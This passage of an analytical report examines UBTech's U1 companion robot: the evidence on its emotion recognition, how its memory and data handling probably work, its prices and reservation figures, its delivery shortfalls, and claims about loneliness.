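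Models built for general use did worse. In *MME-Emotion* (2025), Fan Zhang and colleagues tested 20 of them on eight kinds of emotional task, some harder than naming a feeling, using more than 6,000 video clips. The best recognition score was 39.3%. Newer models have surely improved on that, and a company that trains a model for one narrow test can do much better on it. These results therefore don't disprove UBTech's claim, but they are a good reason to ask the company for the test behind it.

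The robot may also depend on its cameras less than UBTech's description suggests. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared people with versions of GPT-4 and Claude at recognising and reasoning about emotions in social scenes. The models received images of the speakers, the text of the dialogue, or both, and their abilities began to resemble people's. The images somewhat limited the models' recognition of basic emotions, helped with compound ones, and made no significant difference to reasoning. A U1 might therefore get much of the information it needs from a remark such as "my boss shouted at me again". The cameras would matter most in the harder case where the owner sits down without speaking.

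UBTech could settle much of this with a field test. It would need to record people like its customers at home, keep them out of the training data, and have them report how they felt several times a day. It would also need to publish a separate result for each of the 20 or more states, since a good average can hide poor performance on the rare ones.

### Whether a face shows a feeling

A more basic objection is that no amount of training could make faces a reliable guide to feelings. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently. In the studies they reviewed, people scowled in only about 30% of cases of anger. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, so a scowl is poor evidence of anger. Expressions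 vary between cultures too, and in the same person from one situation to the next.

*Do emotions result in their predicted facial expressions?* (Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, 2021) later pooled studies of six basic emotions and found an even weaker connection. The full expected expression accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases, and including partial expressions raised the figure to 23%. If those numbers apply at home, a U1 that relied on sad faces to detect sadness would miss most episodes.

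Other psychologists think the objection is weaker than it seems. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and colleagues (2019) argued in *Mapping the Passions* that researchers had looked for too few emotions and too few signals, since people express many shades of feeling with the voice and body as well as the face. If they are right, the failure of six textbook expressions is weak evidence against a system that looks for richer patterns.

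Cowen and other colleagues supported this view with *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021). They used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that people in different regions tended to make similar faces on similar occasions, such as weddings or sporting events. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence for emotion recognition, because a wedding video shows the occasion and not what a particular guest feels. The software also learned its categories from judgements by English-speaking raters in India.

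UBTech could make a better reply using Barrett's own argument. If the meaning of an expression depends on the person and the situation, a robot that lives with one person for months has an advantage over a camera that records a stranger once. It could learn that its owner frowns when reading, or goes quiet on Sundays before the working week. But it would need to find out when it had guessed wrong, and while some owners would correct it, others would let the mistake pass.

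A companion robot may not need to identify the user's feeling. It can ask "Long day?" whether the user is tired, annoyed or merely late, and the reply will be more informative than the user's face was. This seems to be enough for everyday chat. But UBTech also advertises the U1 for psychological support, where staff or relatives might act on what the robot detects, so mistakes would do more harm.

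### Why most alerts about a rare state would be wrong

Most of a detector's alerts can be false even if it is right 90% of the time. Suppose a user is severely distressed at 2% of the moments when the robot checks. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of those moments, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it raises no alert at 90% of the others. The table below shows the result of 1,000 checks.

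| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector is right 900 times out of 1,000, so its maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But only 18 of its 116 alerts are correct, about 16%. False alarms outnumber true ones because ordinary moments are far more common. A detector that never gave an alert would be 98% accurate. These numbers are illustrative because UBTech has not published sensitivity or specificity for any state.

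At 100 checks a day, this robot would raise about 12 alerts, ten of them false. For half the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98%. UBTech could raise it by requiring stronger evidence for each alert, but the robot would then miss more real distress.

Waiting for a second check would also help. If the two checks erred independently, two alerts in a row would be right about 62% of the time. But they would often make the same mistake, because a person whose resting face looks sad will look just as sad a minute later. Asking the user a question would give the robot more independent evidence than checking the same face again.

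The result depends heavily on how common the condition is. UBTech states in its release that 10% to 20% of people living alone meet the clinical criteria for a mental disorder. At 15%, 61% of the alerts from a screening test with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct. But a disorder lasts for weeks or longer and requires a clinical assessment to diagnose, while Resonance-LM, as UBTech describes it, recognises emotional states. A robot could reasonably respond to a weak alert by asking its owner how they are, but if it phoned the owner's daughter each time, she would soon learn to ignore the calls.

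## What it remembers and where the data goes

UBTech promises a robot that knows its owner better the longer they live together. It relies on Agent Memory OS, software that Cheng says continuously records the user and responds to changes in their condition throughout the product's life. The robot's personality should adapt too. UBTech markets the emotion model as 养成系, a Chinese term for games in which the player raises a character.

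UBTech planned for the robot to receive what its owner had already told the UWORLD phone app, so recording can start before the robot arrives. 顾 reported that the app was ready on launch day, while other coverage gave a mid-July start, and it is unclear whether UBTech kept to either date. The app cannot use the robot's processors, so the robot's earliest memories of its owner would probably come from a server.

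UBTech has published little about how Agent Memory OS works. Its launch release mentions the system in one sentence, promising a "persistent digital life framework". 谢 calls long-term memory one of the weak points of companion AI, so the missing detail matters. The next few paragraphs describe how engineers generally build this kind of memory, but the U1's may differ.

### How a language model remembers

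A language model does not normally learn from its conversations. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so the only new information it can use is the text sent with each request. Memory software therefore stores notes outside the model and adds the useful ones to later requests.

The software first has to select what to keep. Half an hour of talk a day is about 5,000 words, which adds up to only 11 megabytes of text in a year. Video of the owner's 16 waking hours a day, even at 2 megabits per second, would take up more than 5,000 gigabytes. A robot that records its owner's life for years is therefore almost certainly keeping text, perhaps with some pictures. Usually a language model processes each conversation afterwards and saves selected statements, such as "the owner's father has diabetes".

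The software stores each note with its date and an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the owner speaks, it computes an embedding for the remark and looks for notes with similar embeddings. Many systems consider more than similarity. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues ranked the memories of 25 simulated villagers by adding scores for relevance, recency and importance, each between 0 and 1.

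Facts also change, so the software must revise its notes. *Mem0* (2025), by Prateek Chhikara and colleagues, uses a language model to compare each new fact with similar stored ones. The model then adds the fact, updates or deletes an old note, or does nothing.

Suppose an owner mentions in March that her sister Lin is moving to Chengdu for a hospital job. In July she says the hospital thing fell through and "she's back with Mum in Shenzhen". In September she asks the robot whether to visit Lin at the weekend. The table ranks the March and July notes by Park's method. The relevance and importance scores are invented, and the recency score falls by 0.5% a day.

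| Note | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days old: Lin is moving to Chengdu | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| 60 days old: she's back with Mum in Shenzhen | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.69 |

The older note ranks first because it contains Lin's name, and a robot that used only that note would suggest a trip to Chengdu. Giving the model both notes would help if it linked "she" to Lin. Updating the first note in July would be better, but software that overwrote it would lose the fact that Lin had ever left, and the robot might then miss why she was low. It is safer to keep the old fact and record when it stopped being true.

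### How well such memories work

Language models read text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, so half an hour of talk is about 6,700 tokens. *LongMemEval* (2025), by Di Wu and colleagues, tests memory with 500 questions. Its standard chat histories are about 115,000 tokens long, equivalent to 17 days of talking for half an hour a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant conversations, but 61% when given the whole history.

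Systems with an organised memory have since done much better. In *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), Chris Latimer and colleagues raised the score of a 20-billion-parameter model on this test from 39% to 83.6%, and reached 91.4% with a larger model. The software company Mastra reported about 95% in February 2026. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the smaller model would need about 10 gigabytes of memory. The Pro probably runs on an Orin processor, and most versions of Orin could hold a model of that size. A competent memory system could therefore run entirely in the home, though perhaps slowly.

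But an owner may live with a U1 for much longer than 17 days. For *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), Mohammad Tavakoli and colleagues generated conversations of up to 10 million tokens, about four years of half-hour chats. The models they tested struggled more as the conversations grew longer, even with extra software to search the history. Newer models have surely improved, but UBTech has published no score on any memory test, and no owner has yet had a U1 for a year.

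Stale facts like Lin's address are a common failure. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley, 2025) tested systems on facts that later ones contradicted. Every system in the main comparison scored below 10% on questions that required combining several updated facts. False recall is another common failure, and it often begins when the software writes the note. *HaluMem* (Ding Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that memory systems invented or distorted facts while extracting and updating them, and that these errors carried over into their answers.

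Summaries also lose detail. "Dad stopped his blood-pressure pills because they made him dizzy" can become "father has high blood pressure", which omits what a daughter or doctor would need to know. Owners could catch some of these mistakes if they could read the notes, so letting users view their data, as UBTech has promised, would help with accuracy as well as privacy.

### Sensing without a wake word

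UBTech's "proactive care engine" lets the robot decide when to speak, so its microphones and at least some of its cameras must stay on. A smart speaker's microphone also stays on, but a small program checks the sound for one phrase and discards the rest. The U1 has to work out who is in the room, what they are doing and perhaps how they feel.

A robot can keep its sensors on without storing everything they record. For example, a program can turn a picture into the words "owner on sofa, looks tired" and delete the picture within a second. Privacy therefore depends more on how long the robot keeps raw sound and images than on whether its sensors are on. UBTech's release does not give a retention period.

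Even devices that wait for a wake word activate by mistake. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Daniel Dubois and colleagues played television shows to smart speakers and found about one false activation an hour on average. The U1 has a harder task because it has no set phrase to check for. It must distinguish remarks meant for it from phone calls and television, or it could record a soap opera character's divorce as a fact about its owner's marriage.

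An owner can accept UBTech's terms, but a visiting friend or cleaner has not agreed to anything, and the robot may need to recognise these visitors to behave sensibly. TechNode reported a battery life of two to four hours, so a robot meant to greet someone coming home late must spend much of the day plugged in or asleep. If it is plugged in and awake, it will also observe anyone else at home.

### The three privacy layers

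UBTech's release describes three layers of protection: "local-first processing, minimal cloud dependency, and user-controlled hardware safeguards". Reports differ on the first two. According to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1, says orders secure 11,000* (2026), the company said it encrypts all interaction data and stores it locally by default, with no mandatory uploads. 凤凰网科技 and Cheng report a weaker promise, that data goes to the cloud only when necessary. The reports do not explain who decides what is necessary. A software update can also change a default such as local storage.

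UBTech had already advertised local encryption in its June teaser. One X user replied that a robot with "emotional memory" needed serious privacy protection from the first day, as The Online Citizen's *Chinese robotics company teases human-like robots with emotional AI* reported. Encrypting the notes on the device mainly protects them from thieves and second-hand buyers. It does not restrict the robot's own software, which has to decrypt the notes to use them.

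The third layer could be the most reliable, because a switch that cuts power to a microphone works whatever the software does. But UBTech's release does not list the controls. The U1's cameras are behind its eyes, so closing its eyelids might be a natural way to show that they are blocked, although the chest sensors would need a separate control. Using any such switch would also disable much of what the owner paid for, such as the U1's ability to notice that its owner has come home sad.

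### What has to leave the home

Memories stored on the robot can still leave it, because the slow system almost certainly runs in a data centre and can use a memory only if the robot sends it. If the robot sent the slow system a question about Lin, it would send its notes about Lin too.

The table estimates what the robot would have to send.

| Data | When the slow system would need it | Approximate size |
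|---|---|---|
| Text of the recent conversation | Always | A few kilobytes |
| Notes retrieved from memory | Whenever the reply depends on the past | A few kilobytes |
| The user's inferred mood | If the reply is to fit it | A few bytes |
| Sound of the user's voice | If the cloud transcribes speech or judges its tone | 240 kilobytes a minute |
| Video | If the cloud interprets the scene | 15 megabytes a minute |

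The smallest items can be the most revealing, since a few kilobytes of notes could hold a diagnosis, a debt and the name of a lover. Over a year of conversations, the robot might also send most of its memory to the cloud in pieces. So if "minimal" cloud use refers to the amount of data, it is a poor measure of privacy.

UBTech's practice with an earlier robot suggests that the U1 may also send audio elsewhere. The *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy* states that voice data goes to Alibaba Cloud for speech recognition. It also states that users can view live images from the robot's camera in an app, and that UBTech does not store them. The policy does not cover the U1, which has much more computing power and may well recognise speech on board.

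Encrypting the connection would keep out eavesdroppers, but an ordinary cloud model needs the unencrypted text to generate a reply. UBTech could reduce this exposure by using servers like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed in 2024 to process requests without keeping the data. Apple also lets outside researchers inspect the software. UBTech could also offer a mode that uses only models on the robot. Replies would be simpler, but some owners would surely accept that.

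### Viewing, exporting, deleting and training

UBTech says users can view, export and delete their data at any time. This is easy for notes stored as plain text. Deletion gets harder as information spreads, because removing the March conversation about Lin should also remove its summary, its embedding and any copies in backups, the app or cloud logs. Software can rewrite a personality stored as a written profile, but if UBTech adjusts a model's parameters for each owner, removing one conversation may mean retraining from an earlier version. An exported file of notes would preserve the robot's stored information, but another company's companion might not behave like the old one after reading it.

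The main evidence for the promise not to train on users' data is an interview by 罗. Zhou told him that UBTech had built protections into its hardware and software protocols. Jiao said the company does not collect training material directly from users, but his example was the simulated faces used to match expressions to speech. Tam, however, said one reason for entering the home market was the emotional data that robots supply in real use.

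The two statements are compatible if UBTech asks owners for permission or collects the data elsewhere. *优必选首获消费级大单* (2026), from the financial site 中财网, relays analysts' view that the car dealer Yongda, which had ordered 400 U1 Pros, could use its showrooms for data training as well as for rentals and repairs. The data might then come from people shopping for cars.

Zhou's plan to earn income from recommendations creates a similar tension. The robot could keep the owner's tastes private by downloading a list of offers and choosing among them itself. Sending those tastes to advertisers would be simpler and probably more profitable. China's rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers to be able to protect users' privacy, but UBTech would still have to decide how the robot makes recommendations.

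### What researchers have found in other robots

No independent researcher appears to have published an audit of the U1's data traffic, and there has been little time to do one. On 28 September, UBTech told 每日经济新闻 that deliveries had begun, but customer service at its own JD.com shop said the same day that they had not. UBTech has set up an ethics committee and says outside experts will review its products, but neither step replaces measuring what data the robot sends.

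Researchers have found privacy and security problems in other humanoid robots. *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, 2025) reports that a Unitree G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. An attacker within Bluetooth range could also take control of it. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (2017), Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security firm IOActive reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots from six makers, including UBTech's Alpha models. They later made an Alpha 2 stab a tomato with a screwdriver. Those findings are nine years old and don't show how secure the U1 is.

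Problems with robot vacuum cleaners are more relevant to UBTech's promises. In 2024 the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that attackers could switch on the cameras and microphones of several Ecovacs models, and that data remained on the company's servers after users had deleted their accounts. Eileen Guo (2022) reported in *MIT Technology Review* that contract workers had shared online intimate images taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba, including one of a woman on the toilet. The people in those homes had agreed to send data to iRobot, but probably did not expect strangers to look at it.

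Poor security can expose conversations as well as pictures. In January 2026 *Wired* reported that two researchers could read more than 50,000 transcripts of children's chats with an AI toy made by Bondu by logging in to the company's website with a Google account. Bondu fixed the fault quickly after they reported it. These cases do not show how common security faults are in home robots, because researchers publish the faults they find more often than they report that a product passed.

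Weak documentation makes such faults harder to notice. Mozilla Foundation's *Ubtech Jimu Robot Kits* reports difficulty finding the privacy policy for the company's robot-building app. It welcomes the policy's promises not to sell personal information or share it without consent, but objects to a vague clause that allows other uses where local law permits them. Mozilla reviewed the policy and did not test where the data went.

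An owner with some technical skill could check the U1's broadest claims by monitoring its traffic through a home router. Encryption would hide what the robot sends, but not how much it sends or where. A few kilobytes uploaded after each question would probably be text, while a steady 15 megabytes a minute would almost certainly include video. Disconnecting the robot from the internet would show what it can do and remember offline. Finding out what UBTech keeps on its servers would require access to the company.

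### If UBTech ends support

Companion robot makers have shut down before. In December 2024, the American firm Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working because it depended on cloud services. Parents had to explain this to their children. Embodied then released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home, which kept some of the robots working.

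UBTech is in no evident danger of closing, but it loses money. *99 万元赛博伴侣* (2026), by the column 数读社, puts its losses from 2022 to 2025 at more than 4.2 billion yuan and reports that its operations still use up cash. Even if UBTech survives, it could drop the U1. Every robot it sells adds to the cost of running the slow system for years, so an unpopular model would be tempting to cut. On launch day UBTech had not disclosed its full after-sales terms, according to 新浪极客前线's *优必选·优世界U1机器人伴侣官方正品 11.98万起售后为何成核心风险？* (2026).

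If the servers shut down, a U1's notes would remain on the device, but the owner could read them only if the decryption key was also stored there and worked without a UBTech account. A rescue like Moxie's would also be difficult, since the U1 does not support outside software development, as 李佳 (2026) reports in *机器人女友来了！*. UBTech could protect owners by promising to release the keys and a basic local version of the software if it withdrew the service. Until it makes that promise, an owner's best protection is to export the notes regularly, provided the files can be opened without the robot.

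## Prices, reservations and deliveries

UBTech opened reservations for the U1 on 2 June 2026 and announced the final prices at the launch four weeks later. Even the U1 Lite costs nearly three times China's average yearly disposable income, which was about 41,300 yuan a person in 2024. The yuan prices in the table come from Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026), and the dollar and euro amounts are approximate.

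| Version | Yuan | US dollars | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite | 119,800 | 17,650 | 15,500 |
| U1 Pro | 169,800 | 25,000 | 22,000 |
| U1 Ultra, female | 880,000 | 130,000 | 114,000 |
| U1 Ultra, male | 990,000 | 146,000 | 128,000 |

eWeek reported higher prices for buyers outside China. Within China, UBTech offered a discount almost immediately. 东方财富网's *优必选仿生机器人开售，U1 Pro款深夜优惠1万元* (2026) reported that the company took 10,000 yuan off the Pro late at night, just after the launch. This is probably the offer that 文 describes, in which the first 5,000 customers to order before 16 July could pay 10,000 yuan and have it count as 20,000. The Pro would then cost 159,800 yuan. People in the industry expected it to be the main seller, according to 东方财富网.

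The Pro costs 50,000 yuan more than the Lite and adds legs that move only when someone poses them. The Ultra's powered limbs and faster computer add at least another 710,000 yuan, making it more expensive than UBTech's factory robots. The brokerage Daiwa estimated that the average price of a Walker S2 was about 600,000 yuan in the first half of 2026 (cited in 齐, 2026, *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水*). The male Ultra costs 110,000 yuan more than the female one, but both sexes of the Pro cost the same, so the difference may reflect the stronger motors that a taller robot needs to walk.

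The Ultra's closest rival is Moya, a walking android with a woman's face, which the Shanghai company DroidUp presented in early 2026. Moya's skin warms to between 32 and 36 °C. DroidUp planned to charge about 1.2 million yuan, 21% more than UBTech asks for the male Ultra. In the United States, Realbotix advertised its full-body companion robot Aria at $175,000 in 2025.

The Pro is cheap by these standards, but it also does much less. A household could instead consider Neo, a walking robot without a lifelike face, which the company 1X opened for preorder in October 2025 at $20,000. 1X designed Neo to do chores, though it said human operators would remotely guide the robot through tasks it had not learned. The Pro costs $5,000 more and does no chores, so a buyer has to value its face and conversation highly.

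### How the count reached 13,361

UBTech and the press published several reservation totals during June, and the table shows how many reservations a day each new total implies. 每日经济新闻 reported the ten-day figure. The figure for 26 June comes from a 钛媒体 headline, *陪伴类机器人卖了5000台，优必选能松口气了？*, which describes the robots as sold.

| Date | Total | New reservations a day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
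| 7 June | 2,110 | 350 |
| 9 June | Over 3,000 | 450 |
| About 11 June | 3,800 | 400 |
| 26 June | About 5,000 | 80 |
| 30 June | 13,361 | 2,100 |

Reporters at the launch gave different order totals. 王 (2026), in *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万*, quoted James Zhou as saying orders had passed 10,000. TechNode's headline the next day gave 11,000, while 杜 reported 13,361. Zhou's figure is a round number and TechNode's may be an earlier tally, so the reports need not conflict.

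The jump in the last four days probably came from a change in what was counted. The earlier totals may have covered only the shopping site JD.com, where UBTech had opened the pre-sale, whereas UBTech said the 13,361 reservations at launch came from all its online and offline channels. It is unlikely that interest fell to 80 reservations a day and then rose more than twentyfold before most people had seen the robot.

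The shop listings support this explanation. JD.com showed 5,467 reservations and Tmall, another shopping site, showed 80. The remaining 7,814, or 58% of the total, came from channels that UBTech did not itemise and nobody outside the company could check. The JD.com number is only a few hundred above the 5,000 reported on 26 June, which fits the slow growth of mid-June, so the publicly visible part of the count had nearly levelled off by the launch.

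Those 7,814 reservations may be genuine. Visitors could have left deposits at UBTech's showrooms, and car dealers or care homes could have reserved robots in bulk. But the total does not distinguish between a dealer who reserves 500 robots hoping to resell them and 500 people who each want one at home.

### What a reservation was worth

A reservation required a deposit of 3,000 yuan, which is 2.5% of the price of a Lite, 1.8% of a Pro and 0.3% of a male Ultra. 齐 reports that customers could cancel for a full refund until 15 July, which was also the deadline for paying the balance. The business magazine Caixin therefore called the 13,000 "reservation orders" (预约订单) in its report from the launch.

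The reservation count is good evidence that the U1 interested many people, but weak evidence that they would pay 120,000 yuan or more for it. UBTech announced the count and the final prices at the same event, so people had put down their deposits before they knew exactly what the robot would cost. Most had seen it only in promotional videos, and they had given up only the use of 3,000 yuan for a few weeks.

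If every reservation included the standard deposit, UBTech held about 40 million yuan in deposits. Its sales revenue would depend on how many customers paid the balance and which version they chose. The table gives the retail value for three conversion rates.

| Reservations that become sales | Robots | Value if all are Lites | Value if all are Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,361 | 1.60 billion yuan | 2.27 billion yuan |
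| 50% | 6,681 | 0.80 billion yuan | 1.13 billion yuan |
| 15% | 2,004 | 0.24 billion yuan | 0.34 billion yuan |

If every reservation became a sale, even of the cheapest version, UBTech would take in about twice what it earned from full-size humanoids in 2025. Its reported revenue from those sales would be somewhat lower, about 1.4 billion yuan, because Chinese retail prices include 13% value-added tax, which companies exclude from revenue. If only 15% of reservations became sales, the U1 would be a useful sideline.

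Tesla's experience shows how widely the share of reservations that become sales can vary. It took 518,000 reservations for the Model 3 at $1,000 each, and 63,000 of those customers, or 12%, had cancelled by August 2017, soon after the first deliveries. It took more than a million reservations for the Cybertruck at $100 each, but then raised the starting price by half and had built only about 46,000 by early 2025. The U1 deposit, at roughly $440, is between the two. The Model 3 was also a familiar kind of product from a company that already sold cars, whereas nobody knew what it was like to live with a U1.

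UBTech has not disclosed how many customers paid the balance, according to 齐, and Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026), published on 1 September, still repeated the June total. UBTech must have known its conversion rate soon after 15 July, and would have had an obvious reason to publish a high one. Its silence suggests that the rate was disappointing, but does not prove it, since many companies keep such figures from competitors.

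### Who the buyers are

The first U1s went to businesses. 齐 lists the recipients as the Shanghai car dealer Yongda, the Beijing Mercedes-Benz dealer Boshi Group and the South Korean robot theme park Galaxy. The robots greet visitors, show them around and attract customers. This work is quite different from keeping a lonely person company, but it suits the U1 in some ways, because a robot receptionist repeats the same few conversations, can stay plugged in and does not need to remember anyone for years.

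Some of these robots may not have been sold. Boshi signed an agreement with UBTech on 15 July to sell or rent U1s to wealthy customers, and already ran a robot showroom called "Mechanical Eden" at one of its dealerships. 齐 describes Boshi as more of a sales channel than a buyer, and notes that the robots on display may be leased.

Yongda then became the first large customer that UBTech has named. On 11 November it agreed to take 400 U1 Pros by the end of the year for demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, according to 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026). The two companies also plan a showroom in Shanghai for UBTech's whole range. Journalists used the JD.com list price to value the order at 67.9 million yuan, but a customer buying 400 would normally expect a discount.

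Analysts cited by 中财网 think the sales channel matters more than the money. Car dealers could sell the U1 because they have showrooms, repair staff and customers who are used to spending this much on a machine. This seems reasonable, especially since buyers would want to touch the robot and talk to it first. But the robots in Yongda's showrooms still have to be sold to customers, and if nobody buys them, Yongda will not need to order another 400.

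Orders between companies can also overstate demand. In early September, Shao Tianlan, founder of the robotics company Mech-Mind, accused some firms in the industry of inflating their revenue. According to 齐, he said they help set up data-collection centres with local governments, sell robots to those centres, record the revenue and then buy back the data for a small fee. The accusation was about "some companies", not the U1, but it shows why sales to business partners are weaker evidence of demand than sales to households with no other connection to the maker.

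Less is known about private buyers. UBTech aims the U1 at single people and at those over 60, but 齐 expects the buyers to be technology enthusiasts, robot hobbyists and wealthy people who want to try something new or be seen owning it. The company also sees customers among fans of "otome" games, in which the player, usually a woman, courts fictional men. It told Caixin that it would very likely enter that market, and Gasgoo reports that it was already working on official tie-ins with existing characters. However, one anime and gaming fan told 每日经济新闻, in the article that 东方财富网 republished, that the robots had no appeal at all.

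An otome fan may already love a character and want a U1 as a body for it, so the likeness matters most. For a retired widower, the price is a larger obstacle, and he would probably care more about whether the robot understands his speech. The reservation figures do not show how many customers of either kind there are.

### Deliveries and production

Zhou said at the launch that UBTech would try to deliver every reserved robot by 31 December, with the first batch due by mid-September. At the end of August, the company cut its plan. Chief financial officer Zhang Ju said on the results call that UBTech could deliver about 1,500 to 2,000 U1s in 2026, according to 齐. That is 11% to 15% of the June total.

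Deliveries began on 16 September. Later that month, reports appeared that UBTech had postponed the Pro to 30 November. UBTech told 每日经济新闻 that those reports were wrong and that it was shipping in batches in the order of reservation. Its JD.com shop denied that deliveries had begun, which could also be true for the shop's own customers if the first robots went to car dealers and a theme park.

UBTech agreed in November to supply Yongda with 400 robots within seven weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a queue of thousands of people who had supposedly been waiting since June. Perhaps Yongda had reserved its robots earlier and only signed the contract in November. Otherwise, either UBTech let a large customer go first, or so many people had dropped out that the queue was short. Before paying the balance, a private customer would find it useful to know which of these happened.

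UBTech blames production difficulties for the lower target. The U1 needs silicone skin and miniature motors that UBTech's factory robots do not use, so the company has to develop new manufacturing steps. Zhou called the difficulty of mass-producing the robot "rarely seen in history" (叶, 2026, *机器人伴侣价格11.98万至99万，优必选创始人称量产难度“史上罕见”*). According to analysts cited by 中财网, the problems by November included a low yield of usable skins, an unreliable supply of custom motors and a delayed plant in Guangxi.

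The required pace makes this explanation credible. Delivering all 13,361 robots in the 107 days from 16 September to the end of the year would have taken 125 a day. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about five a day. Delivering even 2,000 U1s by year-end would take almost 19 a day, nearly four times that rate, and the U1 is a new product whose face workers partly finish by hand. If UBTech kept delivering 19 a day and no one cancelled, the last customer would receive their robot in late summer 2028.

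Production was almost certainly a constraint, but weak demand may have been one too. If only 15% of customers had paid the balance, UBTech would have needed to build about 2,000 robots, which is the top of its new range. The launch discount and the Yongda order are also consistent with weak demand.

On 12 September UBTech opened a factory that it says can produce humanoids by the ten thousand. But it built the plant for industrial robots, and more assembly space will not help much while good skins are scarce. UBTech has experience making robots in large numbers, having sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half according to Gasgoo, but nearly all of them were small.

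The delay also affects the price. According to the Daiwa estimate, the cost of the parts in a Walker S2 fell from about 350,000 to 180,000 yuan as deliveries grew from around ten to a thousand. (CnTechPost's figure of 500,000 yuan for making a Walker may be older or include labour and other costs.) UBTech would need a similar fall to sell the U1 to ordinary households, and 齐 argues that slow deliveries postpone it. Slow deliveries also postpone the collection of emotional data that Michael Tam hoped to get from robots in use. UBTech said it had gathered about 11 million records from its robots, more than 80% of them from industrial work.

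By mid-November UBTech had apparently not announced how many U1s it had delivered, and no private owner seems to have published an account of living with one. The company's interim results only cover the period to 30 June, before the first delivery. Its annual results, due in early 2027, should give the first audited figures for the U1, if UBTech reports it separately from the Walkers.

### Investors and market forecasts

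Before the launch, UBTech's shares had fallen from more than HK$140 in late February to a low of HK$85.4, below their IPO price, according to 数读社. On launch day they rose by more than 18% at one point but closed 7.5% higher, at HK$102.8. The Hong Kong exchange was closed on 1 July. The shares fell 9.9% on 2 July and rose 17.6% to HK$108.9 on 3 July, 凤凰网科技 reports. By then they had gained about 21% over four trading days, and UBTech was worth about HK$55 billion.

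These swings are too large and contradictory to show what investors thought of the U1, but they suggest that nobody had a settled view of what 13,361 reservations were worth. The Yongda order had no lasting effect on the shares either. According to 中财网, they fell for several days after the announcement, and its analysts attribute the fall partly to doubts about whether UBTech could deliver.

UBTech's finances do not depend on the U1 in the short term. Zhang said the company might make a profit in the fourth quarter of 2026 before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. That profit would come mainly from factory robots. If UBTech delivers 2,000 U1s this year, all of them Pros, they will add about 300 million yuan of revenue after tax. That is around 7% of the humanoid revenue UBTech would need in the second half for Zhou's 80% prediction to come true.

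Longer-term forecasts are much more optimistic. Tam's trillion-yuan forecast for 2036 starts from a Chinese market on the order of 10 billion yuan in 2026, as 刁 (2026) reports in *“陪伴型”超仿生人形机器人首发订单量破万*. This implies a hundredfold increase, or about 58% growth a year for ten years. Tam runs the business that sells the U1, so he has an interest in a high forecast.

Tam's starting figure of 10 billion yuan would buy about 59,000 robots at the price of a Pro. UBTech expects to deliver at most 2,000, worth 340 million yuan at that price. Other makers would have to sell almost thirty times as much to make up the difference, and UBTech claims to be the only company able to produce such robots at scale. Reaching a trillion yuan would require annual sales of nearly 6 million Pros, or 20 million robots if the price fell to 50,000 yuan. Guotai Junan's similar estimate does not confirm Tam's, because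 it describes potential demand and covers more kinds of robot.

An earlier humanoid, Pepper, sold quickly at first. The Japanese company SoftBank introduced it in 2014 as a robot that could read emotions, and sold the first 1,000 to consumers within a minute in June 2015. Pepper cost far less than a U1, and many were soon greeting customers in shops and banks. SoftBank stopped production in 2020, after making about 27,000.

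## Whether machine companions reduce loneliness

UBTech sells the U1 partly as support for mental health. At the launch, Michael Tam called human–robot companionship a new approach to supporting mental well-being. To show the need, UBTech cites 90 million adults living alone, 118 million empty-nest seniors, and mental disorders among people who live alone, but it gives no source for the figures.

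### Living alone and being lonely

UBTech's population figures are old and probably too low. China's 2020 census counted about 125 million one-person households. The 118 million figure matches a projection for 2020 that the State Council published in 2017. That projection covered older people living alone and couples whose children had left. In a 2021 national survey, 14.2% of people over 60 lived alone and 45.5% lived only with their spouse, about 159 million people in total.

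Not everyone in either group is lonely. Psychologists define loneliness as the gap between the social contact a person has and the contact they want. In the 2021 survey, about three-quarters of empty-nesters lived with a husband or wife. Lin, Chen and colleagues found in *Limited Social Support, but Comparable Health Literacy and Service Utilization* that older people who live alone have less social support than those living with family. Some of them are content with that, however. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) report in *Wired for companionship* that over a quarter of older adults worldwide are lonely. If a quarter of China's empty-nesters are lonely, that is about 40 million people, a third of the number UBTech cites.

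UBTech's range for mental disorders, 10% to 20%, is plausible but not unusual. WHO's *Mental health of older adults* (2026) puts the rate at about 15% among all people aged 70 and over, including those who live with others. UBTech's figure therefore doesn't show that living alone causes mental disorders or that company would treat them.

### What the chatbot trials found

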